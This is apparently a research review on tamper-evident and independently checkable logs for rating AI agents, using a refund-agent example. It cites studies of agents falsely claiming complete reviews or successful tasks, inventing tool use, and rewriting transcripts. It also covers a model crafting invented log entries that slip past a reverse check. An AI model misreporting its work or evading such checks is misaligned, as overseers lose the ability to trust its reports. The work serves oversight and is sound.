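      H1  H2  H3  H4 H5  H6
```

The root, H1–7, is the checkpoint. Changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* shows with a tree of four records.

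Suppose a customer holds the root and wants to know whether entry 2 is in the log. The retailer gives the customer the entry and an inclusion proof, which here consists of the three hashes H1, H3–4 and H5–7. The customer hashes entry 2, combines the result with H1 to get H1–2, combines that with H3–4 to get H1–4, and combines that with H5–7. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log when the retailer issued that root.

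Each level of the tree doubles the number of entries that fit and adds one hash to the proof. A million entries need 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A billion entries need 30 levels.

With an inclusion proof, the retailer also doesn't have to show one customer everyone else's refunds. But the proof includes a neighbouring entry's hash, and someone could work out a short entry by hashing guesses and comparing the results. To prevent this, the harness should hash each entry together with a long random number, as in a commitment.

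Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees on a large scale. Its public logs record the certificates that let a browser confirm which website it has reached, so that a website's owner can spot a certificate issued to an impostor. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the system's second version. The logs put a different byte in front of the data when hashing an entry than when hashing a pair of hashes, which stops anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as a log entry.

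They also define the consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the rater took a checkpoint after three entries, when the root was the hash of H1–2 and H3 joined together. The log now has seven entries and a new root. The retailer sends four hashes: H3, H4, H1–2 and H5–7. The rater makes two calculations with them:

- It combines H1–2 with H3 and checks that the result is the old root.
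- It combines H3 with H4 to get H3–4, combines H1–2 with that to get H1–4, and combines this with H5–7. The result should be the new root.

Both calculations used H1–2 and H3, so the first three entries are the same in both versions. The rater can establish this without seeing any of the entries. For a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

These proofs work only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log keeper who knows which checkpoints nobody will examine can tamper with whatever those checkpoints cover. In their design, anyone who adds an entry receives a signed checkpoint and must pass it to auditors at once. Each checkpoint needs at least one auditor, and at least one auditor must be honest. The design doesn't protect against someone who submits bad data.

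### Two versions of the same log

The retailer could also keep two logs, showing the rater one without the £400 refund and a regulator one that includes it. Each log has valid hashes and can grow for years with valid consistency proofs, so neither reader will notice the difference until they compare checkpoints.

Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log operator can get around their auditing in this way. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy outside their specification. Publishing every checkpoint where all readers consult it would work, as would having readers exchange the checkpoints they have seen.

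A more systematic remedy uses witnesses, independent parties that co-sign checkpoints. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed for a log and signs a new one only if a consistency proof shows that it extends the previous one. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough signatures.

More than half of the witnesses must sign each checkpoint. If there are five witnesses and three must sign, two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If four must sign, the retailer would have to corrupt three witnesses instead of one. Requiring only two signatures offers no protection even if all five witnesses are honest, because the retailer could show one version to two of them and the other version to another two.

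Witnesses see only hashes and the number of entries, so even a competitor could act as one without learning about any refunds. They need very little storage. The retailer should not run the witnesses, pay them enough to influence them, or be able to replace those that refuse to sign.

### Timestamps and the gap before the next checkpoint

A timestamping authority can fix a log's date, which a witness's signature alone does not do. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. The retailer then cannot write a log in November and pass it off as one from March unless the authority helps.

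Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, notes that committing to a hash at a given time shows only that the record existed by then, and the commitment can come well after the event the record describes. Someone could also have prepared the record in advance. To rule that out, the rater can send a fresh random number when the test starts and require it in the first entry.

The retailer can edit anything it has written since the last checkpoint. In an earlier example, the agent paid a large refund at 10:00 and a manager approved it at 10:05. If the rater receives a checkpoint at 10:02, it includes the payment but not the approval, so nobody can later swap the two undetected. If checkpoints were hourly and the 10:00 one came just before the payment, the retailer would have until 11:00 to put the approval first.

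The interval between checkpoints is therefore a choice about cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 entries on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a cheaper "layer 2" network built on it. They measured the computing fees on a test network and converted them to dollars at assumed prices, so the amounts are only indicative.

| Entries per checkpoint | Period open to edits, at one entry a second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 network |
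|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

If the refund test produced 2,000 entries, a checkpoint every 100 entries would produce 20 hashes. Recording them would cost about five cents on the cheaper network and nearly $140 on Ethereum. Sending them to the rater's own server would cost almost nothing.

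Agents work in bursts, so if checkpoints depend on the number of entries, recent entries can go without one for a long time when little is happening. An operator might also delay a checkpoint on purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among their system's limitations and note that someone has to monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly. A rater can fix the schedule before the test and count a late checkpoint as a fault.

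### Storage that nobody can overwrite

These methods can detect changes but not prevent them. If the retailer deletes its log, a checkpoint proves that the log existed, but nobody can rebuild 2,000 entries from the checkpoint's 32 bytes. Schneier and Kelsey wrote in 1998 that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires a medium that can be written to but not erased, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

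Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell cloud storage with a setting that prevents a file from being altered or deleted until a set date. This preserves the log's content, which a rater needs to investigate anything.

Write-once storage doesn't replace checkpoints. A retailer with a write-once disk in its own office can fill a second disk with a different log and throw away the first. If it uses a cloud provider, it can put the different log in a second account. A checkpoint held elsewhere identifies which log is the original, and the storage ensures that the original still exists.

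### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can rewrite it. Anchoring a log means publishing its checkpoints on the blockchain, which then serves as a witness and, more roughly, as a timestamping authority.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that anchoring a log in a public blockchain has an advantage in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. Evidence from a timestamp authority, a witness or a transparency log is convincing only to people who accept that source, whereas anyone can look up an anchor on a public blockchain. The anchor also remains available if the log's operator goes out of business.

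This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a reader still has to learn from somewhere which blockchain account belongs to the retailer's recorder, and the retailer still has to hand over the entries and proofs. The paper acknowledges both requirements. It calls anchoring the only configuration it evaluated that allows neutral verification, but none of the others had an outside witness. The paper leaves a direct comparison with timestamping or signed checkpoints to future work, and says that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance.

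A rating normally includes such an agreement, because the retailer accepts the rater's conditions before the test and these can name the witnesses. A buyer who trusts the rater's grade has little reason to distrust its choice of witnesses, at least if several independent ones must sign. Anchoring seems worth the effort mainly when people might suspect the rater of altering records, or when a log must remain checkable after the rater has closed. Brömme, whose proposal uses a blockchain, accepts that the other methods can offer similar properties under different trust assumptions, except for an append-only log inside the operator's systems, which still requires everyone to trust the operator.

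### Two recorders built for agents

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these parts. For each agent action, it stores an entry with eight fields, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It leaves out the model's written reasoning. It links the entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over every hundred of them, links each tree's root to the previous one, and publishes the linked value on a blockchain. With blockchain publication switched on, the researchers' checker detected all the edits, deletions, reorderings and branches in their test.

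In simulated workloads, the median time to record an entry was 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an unprotected log, so the protection added about 28. One entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a tree and sign a transaction. Entries grew from 272 to 512 bytes. On five real runs of a coding agent, the protection added about 14 microseconds per entry. A call to a payment company over the internet takes thousands of times as long, so the added time is no reason to leave a log unprotected.

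The system explicitly does not aim to guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses an entry before the recorder processes it, the log won't show that anything is missing. The researchers suggest running the software that passes on tool calls inside attested hardware, which would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built this.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packages a whole run, instead of single actions, into a "capsule" holding the model calls, tool calls and details of the software environment. The system signs the capsule outside the agent's own process, attaches an RFC 3161 timestamp and enters the capsule in a Merkle log. Witnesses co-sign the log's checkpoints. Another document records where the system removed passwords or other secrets, so that an auditor can receive the capsule without them.

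NovaFabric rejected a capsule when the project's own test suite changed a field, removed the seal or altered the timestamp. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not claim that the system would withstand an attacker who adapts to it, and no independent party has yet checked a capsule with separate software.

Its overhead is less clear. A capsule averaged 76 kilobytes. Across 100 paired runs, recording increased the running time by an average of 3.2%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −10.5% to +16.9%, so the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up on another machine, recording added about 4.6 seconds to each process, however long it ran. That would be a nuisance in a test made up of thousands of very short runs but hardly noticeable in an hour-long run. The paper doesn't report how long sealing takes.

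NovaFabric's stated assumptions matter more to a rater than its speed. Verification relies on the capture software recording events accurately and omitting none, and on whoever holds the signing key being honest. A dishonest key holder can sign a false capsule, and no later check will detect it. If the retailer holds the key, the witnesses can still show that the retailer hasn't replaced the capsule since.

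### The exact guarantee

If a rater holds a checkpoint from 10:04 and receives a log in November that matches it, the rater knows that the entries the checkpoint covers are the ones the log contained at 10:04, in the same order. This holds only if the hash function is secure, the retailer could not change the rater's copy of the checkpoint, and the rater compared the log with the checkpoint.

A seal does not show that the entries were true or complete when the harness wrote them. For example, NovaFabric recorded that stored responses had replaced live tool calls in replayed runs, when the software had made no such substitution. A bug produced this false information, which was then sealed and protected like any other entry.

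## A log can be unaltered and still incomplete or false

Hash chains and checkpoints protect a refund log's integrity, but a log that matches the rater's checkpoint can still list refunds that never happened or leave out ones that did. Financial auditors check for these two faults separately. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2025), the British audit regulator's edition of an international standard, uses "occurrence" to mean that recorded transactions took place and "completeness" to mean that the accounts contain every transaction they should.

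| Property | Question | How the refund log could fail | Where a check starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did the recorded events happen? | It lists an identity check that nobody carried out | An entry in the log |
| Completeness | Does the log include every relevant event? | It omits a second payment for the same kettle | An event in some other source |
| Integrity | Have the entries stayed unchanged? | Someone changes £400 to £40 a week later | A checkpoint held elsewhere |

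Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and made it omit or invent a passage in each of 28 runs, and the chain passed verification every time.

Picking entries from a log can never reveal a missing one. To test completeness, the rater has to pick a payment from the payment company's list and look for it in the log. The IAASB's *Proposed ISA 315 (Revised)* (2019), a draft international auditing standard, says that matching shipping documents with bills may be a better way to find sales missing from the accounts than having a manager review a summary of sales. Shipping documents record goods that left the warehouse even if no one billed for them.

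The auditing standard also lists accuracy as a separate property. If the harness writes £40 when the payment company pays £400, the refund occurred and the log includes it, but the amount is wrong. An entry can also be true but too vague to use. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote, proposes measuring whether the relevant actions appear in the record and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry that reads "Refund issued", with no amount or order number, would score well on the first measure but badly on the second.

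### What a claim must fix before anyone checks it

Whether a record is complete depends on what it has to settle. Nobody needs the temperature of the retailer's server to judge its refunds. Zhao therefore starts from the claim and calls it auditable only if it fixes four things in advance:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
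- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Instead of claiming that its agent took no unauthorised action, the retailer could say: "During the 200 test tasks, every refund over £100 had a manager's approval before payment, as version 3 of our refund policy requires." The payment company's list would show the refunds, and an approval system that the agent can't write to would show the approvals.

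Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each of those actions followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Some violations are omissions, such as issuing a refund without a manager's approval. An auditor can establish such a violation only if the approval record is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the manager may have approved the refund and only the entry is missing.

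### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that some records can't support such a claim, however well the audited party protects them. The audited party here is the agent and the team that runs it. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The audited party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the payment company, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
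- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

Take two possible histories of the refund test. In one, the agent makes two refunds over £100, both approved. In the other, it makes the same two refunds and then a third, for £400, which nobody approved and the harness doesn't log.

The log is identical in both histories, so a rater who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the third refund happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, which leaves only "undecidable". Zhao's lemma generalises this to any claim that holds in one possible history and fails in another with the same records. Any rule that never gives a false verdict must return "undecidable" for such a claim.

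Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change the result when they cover only the retailer's own entries. The harness signs the same entries in both histories, and the rater receives the same checkpoint. Zhao states the corollary that if a violation could always take place without changing the independent records, no such protection can justify "supported". More frequent checkpoints won't help, because the £400 refund never entered the log. Likewise, if only the agent recorded that a manager agreed, the independent records also fit a history in which no manager did.

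The payment company's list does distinguish the two histories, because the £400 refund appears on it in only one. If the approval log is complete and contains no approval for that refund, it contradicts the claim, even if much of the other evidence is missing.

A rater could match 10,000 refunds with their approvals and still be unable to support the claim that every refund was approved, if the agent can also pay refunds in a way that no independent record covers.

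The proofs are short and the lemma is unsurprising, but they are useful for answering an operator who responds to doubts about missing entries by offering stronger cryptography. They also apply a stricter standard than most ratings need. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality, the auditors' term for whether an error is large enough to matter, so a single unexplained one-penny refund can make a claim about thousands of refunds undecidable. A rater may still have good reason to think the claim is probably true.

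### One email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao's worked case again uses the agent that emails documents for a firm. Zhao constructed the records as a teaching example without running an agent, so the case illustrates the definitions but is not evidence of how common such gaps are.

The firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email.

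In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any address and has an approval step, but it contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

In state B, three separately written records agree about one email. The authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment hash as the agent's log. This email followed the policy, but establishing the claim requires matching records for every other email too.

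State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant for the email. The user may well have meant to send it, but a confirmation in the chat doesn't meet the policy, so the email contradicts the whole March claim.

In state D, the agent's log contains no record of a grant for an email, and the server lost its log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao calls the email undecidable and says reporting a violation would be an error, because the grant may have existed. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

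In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists three emails while the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped it, or a person using the same account may have sent it. It is impossible to determine who was responsible for that email without another record, such as an identifier of the program that sent it.

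Zhao hasn't tested the method, but suggests planting known violations in complete records, deleting parts of those records and checking whether auditors reach the right verdicts.

### When outside records are wrong or partial

Independent log writers are sometimes inaccurate. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's audit log for an agent-building product omitted some actions that Microsoft documented as logged, and that some went missing again after a fix. Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) notes that audit records for Microsoft's Copilot assistant lacked details of some files the assistant had used, until Microsoft corrected the records.

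In both cases the logs left something out, and nothing suggests that they contained false events. Omissions alone are enough to break Zhao's second assumption. A payment list that drops an entry can hide a duplicate refund or make a successful task look like a failure. In state C, if the authorisation server had failed to log a real grant, the email would appear to break the policy when it did not. A rater can check for omissions by making a few refunds of its own before the test and confirming that all of them appear on the payment company's list.

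A rater can also receive only some of the entries in a complete outside log. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for agents' actions, points out that an inclusion proof shows only that a given receipt is in the log. If the log's operator holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten pass the check. The paper suggests downloading the full log and searching it locally, or sending receipts to several independent logs and querying all of them.

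Agents can also act where no outside recorder covers them. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording multi-agent systems, puts independent recorders at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents, and numbers the entries at each. If the payment entries run 41, 42, 44, somebody has removed entry 43. But an action that never passes a recorder leaves no gap in the numbers. According to CNA, METR estimated in October that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring when they ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful.

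### Do agents record things they never did?

Zhao's other doubtful assumption is that the audited party never invents an action, but agents often do so in their messages to users. Among the failures that users described in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 cases (10.3%) involved an agent misreporting its own actions. These are complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport their actions overall.

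*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures, in a controlled experiment, how often AI agents overstate what they have reviewed. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, then used the transcripts to check whether each agent had seen at least one distinctive line from every file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The prompts did not encourage lying. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

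*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the refund agent case. It examines customer-service tests in which a program checks the final state of the database, and counts the failed runs whose closing message claimed success. These made up 45% of failures in the airline tests and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where a simulated customer could check the outcome independently. In the retail tests, 3,134 runs succeeded and 895 failed. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the success claims in retail were false.

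False claims of tool use need not involve deceit. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of one class of wrong runs, depending on the model, and traced much of it to the harness. Models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call, so the answer contained a result the model had predicted.

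In the studies by Smyth and colleagues and by Advani, the agent's message contained the false statement, and a transcript or database exposed it. The assumption is therefore safer for tool calls that a harness logs automatically than for anything the agent writes about itself. It can also fail for automatic logs, as it did when NovaFabric recorded substitutions that its software had never made.

If either assumption fails, the same records fit more possible histories. Zhao's results about what records can't support still hold, but a verdict of "contradicted" becomes less certain. In state C, for instance, the evidence that the agent sent the email is the agent's own entry, which the auditor has to trust. That seems reasonable for an entry that counts against the agent, but entries that report successes, which make up most of a score, deserve less trust.

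### A range instead of 92%

The refund agent's log lists 184 successes in 200 tasks, or 92%. Suppose a record outside the retailer's control covers 188 of the tasks and confirms 176 successes. The other eight successes are among the 12 tasks the outside record doesn't cover, so they appear only in the agent's log.

The agent succeeded in 176 of 200 tasks (88%) if all 12 uncovered tasks failed, and in 188 (94%) if all 12 succeeded, so the defensible rating is that range. A rater could lower the upper bound to 92% by accepting the four failures recorded in the log, which the retailer had little reason to invent, but the rating would then depend on the log again.

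The range reflects only the missing evidence. Adding the sampling uncertainty from testing just 200 tasks widens it to about 83% to 97%, from the lower 95% confidence limit for 176 successes to the upper limit for 188. Testing more tasks would reduce the sampling uncertainty, but the six-point gap would remain if 6% of tasks were still missing from the outside record.

The retailer has a case that 92% is the best single estimate if the 12 tasks missing from the outside record resemble the 188 it covers. The outside record confirms all 176 successes logged for those 188 tasks. Even at the error rate from Advani's retail tests, only about one of the eight unconfirmed successes would be false. But if the retailer knew which tasks the outside record would miss, it could have logged the other 188 honestly and invented successes among the 12 that nobody could check.

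The same gap matters more for the claim that every refund over £100 had prior approval. The twelve uncovered tasks make the success rate less precise by a few percentage points, but the log cannot settle the approval claim, because a single unapproved refund over £100 among those tasks would make it false.

### Should a missing record count against the rated party?

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) sets a rule for audit samples. If the auditor can't examine a selected item, for example because the company has lost the documents, the auditor looks for a suitable alternative procedure and, if there isn't one, counts the item as an error. The refund agent scores 88% under that rule.

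The rule counts uncovered tasks as failures. This seems harsh, but ignoring those tasks would reward losing records. The agent would then score 176 out of 188, or about 94%, which is better than its own log shows. If the retailer could also remove the 12 confirmed failures from the outside record, the score would be 100%. Under the rule, losing a record never raises the score, and it lowers the score if the task was a success.

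This doesn't conflict with Zhao's view that a missing grant is not a violation, if the rater words the result carefully. "The evidence confirms success in 88% of tasks" is true whatever happened in the other 12, but "the agent failed 24 tasks" may be false because the evidence establishes only 12 failures.

The cause of the gap should affect how the rater fills it. The FRC's standard requires auditors to investigate the cause of errors, and suggests checking whether the errors have common features and whether someone caused them deliberately. If all 12 tasks involved large refunds, the rater should worry. If the gap came from an afternoon outage that affected all of the payment company's customers, the retailer has done nothing wrong, and a fixed penalty would make the retailer's grade depend on another company's reliability.

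In that case the rater can ask the 12 customers' banks for the transactions, or test the agent again. New tests take less work than reconstructing lost invoices, but they show what the agent does on another attempt, which may differ from the first. The possibility of a retest also gives the retailer a reason to cause gaps when a test is going badly. The rater should therefore decide before the test which causes of gaps justify a retest, and should use new tasks of similar difficulty.

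Often the missing tasks won't affect the decision. An older audit sampling rule, which the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, has since amended, let auditors leave an item unexamined if counting it as an error would not change their evaluation. The refund agent would pass at a pass mark of 85% even if all 12 missing tasks failed, and would fail at 95% even if all 12 succeeded. A pass mark of 90% requires 180 successes, so the rater has to check the missing tasks. Four confirmed successes among them would be enough for a pass, and nine confirmed failures would rule one out.

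## Records kept outside the rated system's control

A rater can't tell from a refund log alone that a payment is missing, so the rater needs a second record of the same events from a source other than the harness. Dai and colleagues' Hearsay benchmark, the source of the survey of sixteen agent frameworks, provides the most direct evidence on how much a second record helps. It tests how well people and models can check a harness's record by reading it, and how well a program can check it against a second record.

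### Logs that lose entries without any tampering

The survey covered sixteen open-source harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but not Claude Code, whose source is not public. None kept a record that an outsider could check. On a five-step scale that the researchers applied afterwards, fourteen were at the bottom because they either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite the record in normal use. The other two only add to their records. Reaching the middle step requires a second writer outside the harness.

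Two people re-judged 33 of the language model's verdicts on other properties in the survey and agreed with 26, one short of the 80% target the researchers had set. On record-keeping, a model from a second vendor disagreed with the first model about only one framework, and a blind human review upheld the first model's verdict.

Aider, a coding tool, was the harness whose hash chain passed verification even though 28 records were false. In 14 runs, the researchers made aider leave the model's reply out of the record. In the other 14, aider added a closing claim, which the model never wrote, that the agent had re-run all the tests and they had passed.

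Unmodified, the widely used coding harness SWE-agent omits some tool calls from its saved records. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also omits both when it rejects a call's arguments. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 runs. These two behaviors account for 35 of the missing calls.

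SWE-agent doesn't carry out the calls it refuses, so these gaps hide attempts more than actions. Attempts can still matter to a rating. If the refund agent requested two forbidden £400 refunds in one reply and then requested a permitted one, a log like this would contain only the permitted refund. In the whole study, only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

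### What readers notice

For the main experiment, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen short coding tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Three models then read the records and tried to name the software fault the agent had been working on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. Given only the finished code, none got above 17%, so the records are useful to a reader who can trust them.

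The models were much worse at judging what their answers were based on. They estimated that 87% to 96% of the passages they cited came from something other than the agent's own words. The actual share was 41% to 69%, depending on the model, even counting tool output that the harness had copied in. Only 16% to 22% came from material written outside the harness.

To test whether readers notice tampering, researchers altered each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing one entry. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Readers then saw one copy at a time.

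| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected 85% of the changes, but that result is less impressive because it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Claude Sonnet 5 performed best, though it missed half of the changes. The size of the change had little effect on its detection rate.

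The researchers also asked two of the models directly whether each aider record was faithful. Neither could tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro suspected the honest records more often than the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 5 caught the invented sentence in all 14 records that contained one. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 11 of those 14 records unfaithful, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones. When asked only what had happened in the run, even Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

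In the earlier arithmetic, a clean record left the rater 97% confident that a system was good if no records were edited, but 82% confident if bad systems could clean up 80% of their bad records. Also rejecting every record that Claude Sonnet 5 called altered would raise the 82% to about 89%, but about 5% of honest systems would wrongly lose their grade.

### A ledger at two boundaries

A harness has to call a model, and it has to act on something outside itself. Dai and colleagues put a second writer at both points and keep its account, the ledger, outside the harness:

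1. A proxy, which is a program that relays messages, sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply.
2. A monitor on the machine logs every process that starts and every file that changes. In later tests it also logs exit codes, the numbers that programs return to report success or failure.
3. Both write to a hash-chained database that accepts new rows but no changes or deletions, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Another process copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, which exposes later edits.
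4. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool output.
5. A program looks in the record for every unit in the ledger. Any that it can't find are omissions.
6. It then looks in the ledger for every unit in the record, which the researchers call the reverse check. Units with no counterpart are inventions or rewrites, unless they fall under a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

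Suppose the model asks the payment tool for a £400 refund and the harness logs £40. Comparing the tool's ledger with the harness's log in both directions reveals a £400 request missing from the log and a logged £40 request that the model never made.

The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each record format. Leaving the comparison to a program seems wise, because the three models named the fault no more often when the researchers gave them the ledger along with the record. The researchers didn't test whether a model could use the ledger to find alterations.

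### How well the comparison works

On the 28 false aider records, the two checks found every omission and every invented sentence. That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had planted. A fairer test used 115 altered records from runs driven by a DeepSeek model, and nobody had consulted those runs when writing the rules for splitting records. Applied to one record at a time, the checks found 109 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions.

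The false-alarm rate on that set is harder to interpret. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger has no copy of it. The check flagged one clean record after the researchers extended the exemption for this to more harnesses, but they had seen the data by then.

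They therefore fixed every rule and exemption before a new set of runs with three harnesses and GPT-5.5. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. With so few records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different task, the check flagged all 199, so the rules weren't too lax to flag anything. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, from which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls, but missed four others with the same fault.

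With these figures, the earlier calculation again gives about 97% confidence for a rater that rejects every flagged record, even if bad systems still try to clean up 80% of their records. This assumes that the results for coding also hold for refunds, which nobody has tested.

Tests on two more harnesses, added later under the same rules, detected 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check raised no false alarms. Five of those 52 detections depend on a way of reading one harness's database that the researchers chose after the test. They report this along with the other predictions that failed. Of the 59 predictions they registered for the later experiments, 45 held as written.

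The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to get invented claims past the reverse check. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether a sentence had occurred, not how often. A system could exploit this in a refund log by copying one real identity check into another customer's case. After a one-line change, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, whereas the original had flagged none of them.

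Model traffic cannot expose a false log entry if the harness gives the model the same false information. In a further test, altered software turned failing test results into passes before either the model or the record received them, so a ledger kept only at the model boundary would have confirmed the false result. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without falsified results.

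The ledger needs to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The version that was built stored 2.78 times as much, because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system saved each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

The study is a preprint covering fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and the researchers themselves ran the only sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked. The method has some built-in blind spots, because nothing checks the prompts that a harness writes, and the monitor records only an exit code for the last tool output, not its text. The test environment was also a single computer, whereas the important event for the refund agent happens at the payment company. An exit code would show that the refund tool had run, but not whether £40 or £400 left the account.

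### Gateways that every action must pass

A gateway is a checkpoint on the agent's only route to the outside world, and it logs each action that goes through it. Zhao accepts either a gateway's log or an independent record of effects, such as the payment company's list, as the counterpart to an agent's own log. A gateway's log has the advantage of including refused requests, but it can't show what the receiving company did with a request.

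A logging proxy captures all of an agent's traffic only if the agent has no other way out of its network. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness in a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. In an earlier trial of the same isolation, the harness could no longer download a list of model settings, so it fell back on an output limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) instead of 128,000, and seven runs ended after a single call. The researchers noticed, set the limit by hand and repeated the test. A rater that missed such a fault would have blamed the agent for the proxy's effects, so it makes sense to run a few tasks with and without the proxy before grading.

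Preventing an agent from editing its log is a smaller step than having another party write the log, but it is still worth doing. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents write a plain log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite, and recommends append-only storage that only the harness can write to. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents. Two rewrote their own transcripts when running in a bypass mode, and all three loaded a forged entry as though a user had written it when they resumed a session. Tampering with the log can therefore corrupt the agent's later behaviour as well as the evidence. Restricting write access prevents this kind of tampering by an agent, but the retailer still controls the harness.

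Most work on tamper-proof logs also neglects whether a ledger stays complete and fast under real load, a question that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) raises. A gateway that falls behind must either delay the agent or let actions through unrecorded. For a rating, it should delay the agent, because a slow test is easier to correct for than a gap in the record that appears only when the agent is busiest.

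### Receipts signed by the service that received the call

The payment company could also sign a receipt for every call it receives. *Notarized Agents* specifies a protocol for this called Sello. It refers to the person or company that the agent acts for as the owner. A refund would work like this:

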